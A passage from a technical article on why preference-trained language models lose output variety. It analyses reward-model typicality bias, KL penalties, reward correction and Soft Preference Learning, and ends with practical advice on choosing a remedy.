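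The sharpening formula does not describe a model's layers, so it does not predict this result, and the result is not evidence for it. Zhang, Wang and Soh tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the method works on much larger ones.

### A larger KL coefficient

The most obvious way for a developer to restore variety is to raise $\beta$, since $\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$. The exponent $\gamma$ approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows but stays above 1 while $\alpha$ is positive. True utility enters as $r_{\mathrm{true}}/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the preference for good answers just as much as the preference for typical ones.

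He, Fried and Welleck tried a stronger KL penalty in theorem proving, but their experiment doesn't test this remedy because their reward had no typicality term for the penalty to weaken.

### Subtracting typicality from the reward

A more targeted remedy is to estimate the typicality weight and subtract that much typicality from the reward. With an estimate $\hat\alpha$, the corrected reward is

$$r(x,y)-\hat\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+(\alpha-\hat\alpha)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

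Putting this into the general optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+(\alpha-\hat\alpha)/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the estimate is exact, the exponent is 1 and true utility keeps its full effect. But training divides any error in the estimate by $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. An estimate of 0.15 gives an exponent of 0.5, which makes the model more varied than its reference policy on a tied set. An estimate of 0.25 gives an exponent of −0.5, which makes the least typical answers in that set the most probable.

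The HelpSteer estimate is a problem here too, because it may include $\kappa$, the part that reflects qualities such as coherence. Subtracting the whole estimate leaves an exponent of $1-\kappa/\beta$ on a tied set and, on average, cancels the reward for the coherence that comes with typicality, so the text could become both odder and worse.

The correction must also use the same units as the estimate. Multiplying HelpSteer's per-token slope of 0.57 by total log-probability would give 125-token answers an exponent of about −4.7 at $\beta=0.1$.

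Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work, and mention existing methods that adjust rewards for length and style. The possible gain looks limited on their figures, because a perfect correction anchored to Tülu 3's SFT model would return the diversity of Tülu 3's poems to roughly the SFT level, well below what changing the prompt already achieves.

### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

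To let developers control variety and closeness to the reference policy separately, Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning. It splits the KL penalty into the cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, and the entropy, $H(\pi)$. With $\eta$ for the entropy weight and $\lambda$ for the cross-entropy weight (they write $\alpha$ and $\beta$), the objective is

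$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\eta\,H(\pi)-\lambda\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\lambda/\eta}\,e^{r/\eta}$. If the reward contains a typicality term with weight $\alpha$, this becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{(\lambda+\alpha)/\eta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\eta}\right).$$

Setting $\lambda=\eta=\beta$ gives the usual exponent, $1+\alpha/\beta$. Lowering $\lambda$ to $\beta-\alpha$ reduces the exponent to 1 and is equivalent to subtracting typicality from the reward. Raising $\eta$ to $\beta+\alpha$ also does this, but it weakens the effect of true utility.

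The table compares the options when $\alpha=\beta=0.1$. The two jokes in the first pair are equally good, but the reference policy is twice as likely to produce one as the other. The two jokes in the second pair are equally typical, but one has a true utility 0.3 higher.

| Change to training | Exponent | Odds between equally good jokes | Odds in favour of the better joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
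| Double $\beta$ | 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Double only the entropy weight | 1 | 2 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Subtract typicality exactly | 1 | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Doubling the entropy weight alone is better than doubling $\beta$, because it removes more sharpening for the same loss of preference for good answers. Exact subtraction would be better still, but it depends on a good estimate of $\alpha$.

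Slocum and colleagues tested the entropy option by keeping $\lambda$ at 0.1 and raising $\eta$. At the optimum, this raises the ordinary aligned policy to the power $\lambda/\eta$, which is the same as applying a temperature of $\eta/\lambda$ to whole completions. This avoids the distortions of changing the temperature one token at a time.

One experiment compared Soft Preference Learning with ordinary DPO at various temperatures, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human preference data. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality in all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. In six of them, it also beat every other sampling method tested, including ones that cut off improbable tokens. In two-sentence stories about a doctor, a token temperature of 1.4 produced non-words, while a whole-completion temperature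 of 2 brought new names and plots with much less damage to the text. Quality eventually fell as the entropy weight rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

Another Mistral model answered each of a set of mathematics problems 128 times. Ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result there with 84 attempts. It also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, and the model eventually became better calibrated than it had been before preference training.

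These results are good evidence that the remedy works, but not that typicality bias is the cause. A higher entropy weight flattens the whole policy, so it would also counteract majority taste, the cause Slocum and colleagues had in mind.

### Is inference too late?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 study that training determines the loss of variety and that changes at inference time alone cannot address it. They base this on making the Think models answer without reasoning, which is very different from asking for several answers at once. List prompts, verbalized sampling and Gacha Decoding all get more varied output from unchanged weights, which contradicts the general claim about inference-time changes.

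The claim is more plausible if it is limited to direct requests for one answer. The weights determine how concentrated those answers are, and better prompts work around that concentration without changing it. Even with verbalized sampling, Tülu 3's poems lacked a third of the base model's diversity, though some of what was missing may be bad poetry not worth recovering.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend that developers draw fine-tuning examples from many models instead of one or two. They expect this to slow the loss of diversity more than prevent it, because the Think and Instruct lines ended with similar diversity despite their different data. They think a lasting improvement will need a different training objective, such as one with an entropy constraint, and Soft Preference Learning is a step in that direction.

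### Choosing a remedy

For brainstorming and short answers, a plain list is the sensible first attempt, and its length is worth tuning. For stories, verbalized sampling with step-by-step thinking is the next thing to try, followed by planning with random choices if the user can afford the extra calls. A user who wants only one answer can ask for five and let a random number generator pick, but must pay and wait for all five.

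Choosing among several models for each prompt also helps. Liu and colleagues found that none of 18 open models gave the most varied good answers to every prompt. They scored each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct answers and dividing by the maximum possible total. On real users' prompts, the best single model averaged 23.8%. A program trained to predict the best model for each prompt reached 26.3%, and choosing the best model in hindsight would have given 33.0%.

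Simulating a population also requires the answers to vary in the right proportions. Picking uniformly from a list would make rare opinions as common as popular ones. Sampling by the model's stated probabilities is more suitable, provided someone checks them against real data. Zhang and colleagues did such a check with simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched real donation amounts about as well as a smaller model they had fine-tuned on human conversations.

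If a service has to give one quick answer at a time, restoring layers or changing the training is more attractive, since neither adds computation to each answer. A developer should first find out which stage of training removed the variety. Broader examples are the natural remedy if SFT removed it, and a higher entropy weight if preference training did. Subtracting typicality is worth trying only when the ratings distinguish a preference for familiar text from a preference for good text, and HelpSteer's ratings do so only roughly.
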